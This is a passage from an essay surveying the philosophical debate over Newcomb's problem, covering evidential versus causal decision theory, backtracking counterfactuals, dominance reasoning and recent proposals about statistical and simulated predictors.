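Nozick's remark that a two-boxer should bet on getting only $1,000 does not by itself show that one-boxers do better on average. In the 100,000-player example, 89,991 of the 89,992 two-boxers get $1,000, so the bet is an excellent one even though one-boxers do worse on average. Only Nozick's statement that all the one-boxers got the million supplies the missing information about them. He added these details after setting out the problem, to strengthen the argument for one-boxing. Levi's objection is therefore fair to the many retellings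 that leave them out, but not to the whole of Nozick's discussion.

Richmond Campbell, who co-edited a 1985 anthology on the problem, argued that it is too indeterminate to support either principle without Horgan's conditions. But he thought that adding them gives the problem so much structure that people simply apply the principle they already hold, so their answers can't confirm it. Two-boxers such as David Lewis would take both boxes even if they knew they would get only $1,000 by doing so. Accepting the conditions therefore doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing, and people who agree on every probability in the story still disagree about what to do.

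Horgan later expressed the predictor's reliability differently, as the premise that the chooser has "act-independent knowledge" that the forecast is very probably right (quoted in thiagovscoelho's 2025 blog post *Against Newcomb*). Such knowledge doesn't rest on evidence about which act she will perform. thiagovscoelho objects that nobody can have it, because knowing that an act will match a forecast requires knowing both, or knowing of some mechanism that connects them and leaves no real decision to make. This seems too strict, since people trust tomorrow's weather forecast before hearing it because of the forecaster's record. The 100,000-player example supports a better objection. Before she considers her own choice, each player can be 90% confident that the forecast about her is right, but for those who take one box, it is right less than 0.1% of the time. Horgan needs the chooser to remain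 confident after she learns which choice she will make.

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, discuss a version of the problem that states this requirement directly. The million is probable given one-boxing and improbable given two-boxing, and the chooser doesn't influence it. They reject this version as well. The probability of the million given one-boxing is the probability of both together divided by the probability of one-boxing. If a rational chooser is certain to take both boxes, the probability of one-boxing is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. She would have to consider one-boxing possible before she could use the conditional probability, but they think she could consider it possible only if she had already accepted that probability. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem's legitimacy against them. Their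 argument assumes that a rational chooser starts out certain that she will take both boxes, but someone who is still deciding need not be certain of that.

Weber doesn't use the predictor's record. He credits Cargile and Levi with related arguments that the probability of a correct forecast must depend on the choice, and so can't be an independent input to the calculation. In his own model, the chooser asks how likely the predictor is to learn her choice before the contents of the second box are final. If this probability is *p*, taking only the second box is at least as good as taking both whenever *p* × $1,000,000 is at least $1,000, so *p* need only be 0.001. But in this model her choice might influence the money, which Nozick ruled out, so we can't use Weber's result to decide what to do in the original problem.

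### Olin and the predictor's record

Craig cites Olin beside Cargile on when dominance is valid, but he doesn't connect her with Schlesinger's argument or Levi's. The 1978 reprint of Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* is on pages 369–383 of a collection edited by Hooker, Leach and McClennen, and Olin's second paper is on pages 385–398 of the same collection. Bibliographies assign the two papers to different volumes, but the page numbers suggest that the editors put them side by side. Their placement isn't evidence that Olin answered Levi.

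The restriction on dominance that Craig attributes to Olin treats reliability differently than Schlesinger, Cargile and Levi do. If Schlesinger is right that the predictor's record is worthless, the million is equally probable given either choice, and the restriction allows the two-boxer to use dominance. The effect of Levi's objection is less obvious. Probabilistic dependence runs in both directions. If people usually do what the predictor forecasts, whichever choice it forecasts, and it sometimes forecasts each one, then the million must be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The chooser can know this without knowing how often the predictor makes each forecast, and so without being able to calculate the expected utilities.

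Applying the restriction therefore requires less information about the predictor than arguing for one-boxing does. Someone who accepted both the restriction and Levi's objection would have to give up the dominance argument for taking both boxes, and would have no expected-utility argument for either choice.

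## Did later work settle which kind of independence matters?

In the abstract of her 1978 paper, Olin describes a Being who has correctly predicted the choices of all previous players, so the next player is almost certain that he has predicted hers. If some of those players took one box and others took both, their winnings show how reliable the Being is for each kind of chooser, which is the information Levi found missing. Olin ends the abstract by asking what the player should do, without answering. The abstract does not indicate whether she kept, extended or revised the restriction on dominance that Craig attributes to her first paper.

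Later writers seldom mention Olin by name. Craig cites her 1978 paper once, in a note on philosophers who take both boxes, but the citation follows "Cf.", which can introduce either an ally or an opponent. Her subject still received a lot of attention after 1976, mainly because philosophers began to calculate expected utility differently.

### Stalnaker's proposal

Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed the new method. Robert Stalnaker had written the letter to Lewis, a fellow philosopher, in May 1972, when he had just discovered Nozick's puzzle, but it did not appear in print for another eight years. For an act A with possible outcomes S₁, S₂ and so on, he defined expected utility as

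P(if she did A, S₁ would happen) × value of S₁ + P(if she did A, S₂ would happen) × value of S₂ + …

Jeffrey's method uses the probability of S₁ given A, which may be high only because A is a sign of S₁. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count this as a reason to do A, since someone who did A for that reason would be trying to change the evidence while knowing that the facts would stay the same.

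Stalnaker's example was a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both smoking and cancer. Stalnaker gave no figures, but suppose that 25% of smokers and 5% of other people get cancer. Jeffrey's method attributes the whole difference of 20 percentage points to smoking. On Stalnaker's method, smoking adds 20 points to the man's risk if it causes cancer and nothing if the gene does, so he should count it as adding 10.

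Stalnaker also noticed that a causal connection and a merely statistical one might cancel out. Suppose a nasty-tasting tonic cuts the risk of a heart attack from 40% to 20% in people with weak hearts, while everyone else's risk is 20% with or without it. Everyone with a weak heart feels like drinking the tonic and does so, without knowing why, and nobody else drinks it. Drinkers and non-drinkers then have heart attacks equally often, so the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. A man who relied on that alone would reason that he is better off without the nasty taste whether or not he has an attack. But if his heart is weak, skipping the tonic doubles his risk. Probabilistic independence is therefore not enough to justify dominance reasoning, and anyone who requires both kinds of independence, as Craig says Olin did, has a good reason to include the causal kind. Newcomb's problem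 raises the opposite question, whether causal independence is enough without probabilistic independence.

### Gibbard and Harper's calculation

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, said that it is. Their essay appeared in the same volume as Olin's second paper, though they had already circulated it as a working paper in January 1976. They start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. They call the answers counterfactuals, statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen".

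For the boxes, this leads to the calculation that two-boxers already made. Taking both would not remove the million and taking one would not put it there, so it has the same probability on either choice. For three sample probabilities, the expected values are:

| Probability that the million is there | Take only the second box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
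| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in every row. More generally, when the acts don't influence the states, an act that does better in every state has the higher expected value. On this method, causal independence is enough for dominance reasoning to apply, and the predictor's record makes no difference.

Gibbard and Harper supported the method with a story about King Solomon, which Craig retells. Solomon wants to commit adultery. He learns that kings without charisma tend to face revolts, that charisma is purely genetic, and that abstaining would be evidence that he has it. He would be glad to learn that he would abstain, but abstaining would not make him charismatic. Gibbard and Harper concluded that an act's utility should be its "genuine expected efficacy" in bringing about what the agent wants, not how welcome news of the act would be.

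The story resembles Nozick's hereditary disease example and shares its weakness. If temptation is as good a sign of Solomon's genes as adultery is, he already has the bad news about them once he is tempted, and Jeffrey's method also allows him to commit adultery.

### Why the two-boxer isn't rich

Lewis took the same side. According to Craig, he agreed with the one-boxer that she will be a millionaire if she takes one box and won't be if she takes both. He was persuaded to take both by the counterfactual that if he took only one box, he would be $1,000 poorer than he will be after taking both. In "'Why Ain'cha Rich?'" (1981), he answered the taunt in the title by saying that the riches had been reserved for the irrational.

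Jeffrey's method and Gibbard and Harper's can give the same value for taking both boxes. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, someone who has decided to take both should think she has a 10% chance of the million and value her choice at $101,000. Taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000 to her on Jeffrey's method, but $100,000 on Gibbard and Harper's, because the box is probably empty and would still be empty if she took it alone.

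One-boxers find this hard to accept when they look at the winnings. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argued in 2012 that one-boxing "has a better average return" (quoted in Neal's 2026 *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). They are right about the averages. If 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group, the one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000.

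But 900 of the one-boxers had a full second box, compared with only 100 of the two-boxers. Among people with a full box, and also among those with an empty one, two-boxers got $1,000 more. Similarly, a hospital that takes the sickest patients can have the worst survival rate in a city and still be the best place to go, however sick one is. The one-boxer will answer that people don't know what is in their box when they choose, and that their choice is excellent evidence about it. That is true, but the two-boxer has already rejected this appeal to conditional probability, so the averages give her no new reason to change her mind.

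### Horgan's counterfactuals

Stalnaker's formula favors two-boxing only if the choice would make no difference to whether the million is there. Terence Horgan denied this in "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" (1981).

Philosophers often explain counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true if I get that amount in the closest world where I take both, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. Which world is closest depends on which similarities matter most. Lewis normally held the past fixed, so the contents of the box stay the same. Horgan thought the predictor's accuracy should take priority in this problem, so the closest world where a one-boxer takes both is one where the predictor foresaw it and left the second box empty. Counterfactuals on which a different present act would mean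 a different past are called *backtracking*.

With these counterfactuals the formula gives a different answer. If the chooser is 90% confident in the forecast and holds its correctness fixed, the probability that the million would be there is 90% if she took one box and 10% if she took both. The values are again $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Craig points out that Horgan's analysis closely resembles Ferejohn's table, in which the columns record whether the predictor is right.

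Horgan defended his reading by arguing that the chooser is virtually certain that the predictor is right, whatever she believes about which choice she will make. Worlds in which it errs are therefore almost certainly not actual, and she should ignore them when she decides. He thought the two-boxer has no comparable argument and can only repeat that she would get either $1,001,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one, or $1,000 with both and nothing with one. That claim is true only if one already holds the past fixed.

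Ellery Eells objected that Horgan's argument is circular too. Eells took Horgan to mean that the chooser's certainty about the predictor must be independent of her choice in the sense that the predictor would still be right if she chose differently, which already assumes backtracking. Horgan replied that he meant only that the chooser's reasons for trusting the predictor include no beliefs about how likely she is to take one box or two, and that this weaker claim can be stated without counterfactuals.

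The reply answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that when two things reliably match, someone can change one by changing the other. Someone may be virtually certain, before looking at either, that her barometer agrees with the weather, and still know that pushing the needle to "fair" would not stop the rain. A one-boxer can say that pushing the needle ruins the barometer, whereas the predictor's record already includes people who thought hard before choosing, so she can trust the prediction to match whatever she decides. The two-boxer also expects the prediction to match her choice, but denies that this gives her any control over the money.

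Eells proposed his own rule for two-boxers, under which the closest world where someone does an act may differ from the actual world only in what the act causes. Horgan and Craig both objected that this rule assumes the answer, and it seems unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already a two-boxer.

By 1985 Horgan had reluctantly called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate". A two-boxer can consistently refuse to justify her reading of counterfactuals in non-counterfactual terms. Craig thinks Horgan gave up too easily, and points to Horgan's own variant in which taking both boxes leads to the chooser's death. But if taking both boxes would cause her death, it no longer dominates taking one. If the predictor has already arranged her death because of its forecast, taking one box won't save her, so the argument for taking both is unaffected by the higher stakes.

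Others have asked how much depends on backtracking. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues against John Martin Fischer's claim that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. *Two-boxing is irrational* attacks the two-boxer's ban on backtracking. Anyone who holds the past fixed must deny either that the predictor would have foreseen one-boxing if the chooser had taken one box, or that it would have foreseen two-boxing if she had taken both, even if the predictor is in fact always right. This is odd as an account of English, because people often assert such conditionals. Lewis could reply that English allows several readings of them, and that a decision requires the reading that tracks the act's effects.

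Two-boxers can also do without Gibbard and Harper's use of counterfactuals. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that counterfactuals sometimes fail to track causes, and that Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence doesn't fit the correlation in Newcomb's problem. In Lewis's version of causal decision theory, as Neal quotes it, the chooser weighs hypotheses about what depends on her acts, using probabilities that are not conditional on the act, and two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage.

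### Can deliberation remove the conflict?

Eells also tried to show that the two methods agree. He argued that an ideal deliberator learns so much about her own reasons that her act gives her no further evidence about anything it doesn't influence. The states would then be independent of her acts in both senses, and everyone could use dominance. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* replies that this would not rescue Jeffrey's method in general, because some problems like Newcomb's have no dominant act. But it accepts that Eells's conclusion would follow where the rational act is dominant.

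*The philosopher's paradox*, a recent argument for one-boxing, may contain an accidental example. It holds that a rational person's intentions must be coherent over time, and compares this with a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. It also includes a story, which Neal discusses, about a game show with an oracle who is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes while her friends nod, and goes home with $1,000.

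Neal objects that she could have worked out beforehand that the second box was empty, because she knew what the oracle had asked and how philosophy students choose. Given what she knew, the million was equally improbable whichever choice she made. Even the strictest version of the restriction would let her use dominance, so the story doesn't count against two-boxing. Neal thinks a proper Newcomb problem must exclude this kind of knowledge, so that nothing the chooser knows about herself changes the probability, given her choice, that the forecast is correct.

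### Where opinion stands

Philosophers still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned toward one, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one. So most specialists accept that causal independence is enough, but the sample is small, and some of them may have entered the field because they already found causal reasoning convincing.

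Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, tried again in August 2026. He thinks philosophers still disagree because they have not considered the problem in concrete terms, so he describes predictors that someone could build now. Such a predictor might sort people into groups, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict each person's choice from the choices of others in the group. It would not need to be very accurate, since the two methods conflict at any accuracy above 50.05%. The threshold would rise only to 55% if the large prize were just ten times the small one.

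Nozick thought the predictor must be almost certain to be right, and presumed that if it were only 60% accurate, everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would take only one, and anyone who follows Jeffrey's method should, since one-boxing is then worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. He accepts that high accuracy makes the problem cleaner, because someone facing a 90% accurate predictor may suspect that she is in the unusual tenth it gets wrong, which is harder to believe at 99.99%.

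Neal hopes everyone will see that taking both boxes is right when the predictor is an ordinary statistical procedure. Like Nozick's disease example, this appeals to intuition about a clearer case, and a committed one-boxer can resist it in the same way. But it does show that the conflict can arise outside science fiction.

Neal recommends taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious too if, as functionalists hold, the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness. The chooser could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the million goes into the box. If she cares only about what the real person receives, and thinks there is at least about one chance in a thousand that she is the simulation,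 one-boxing has the higher expected value even by the two-boxer's own method. Because her choice may influence the money, causal independence also fails, and a two-boxer can take one box without giving up her principle.
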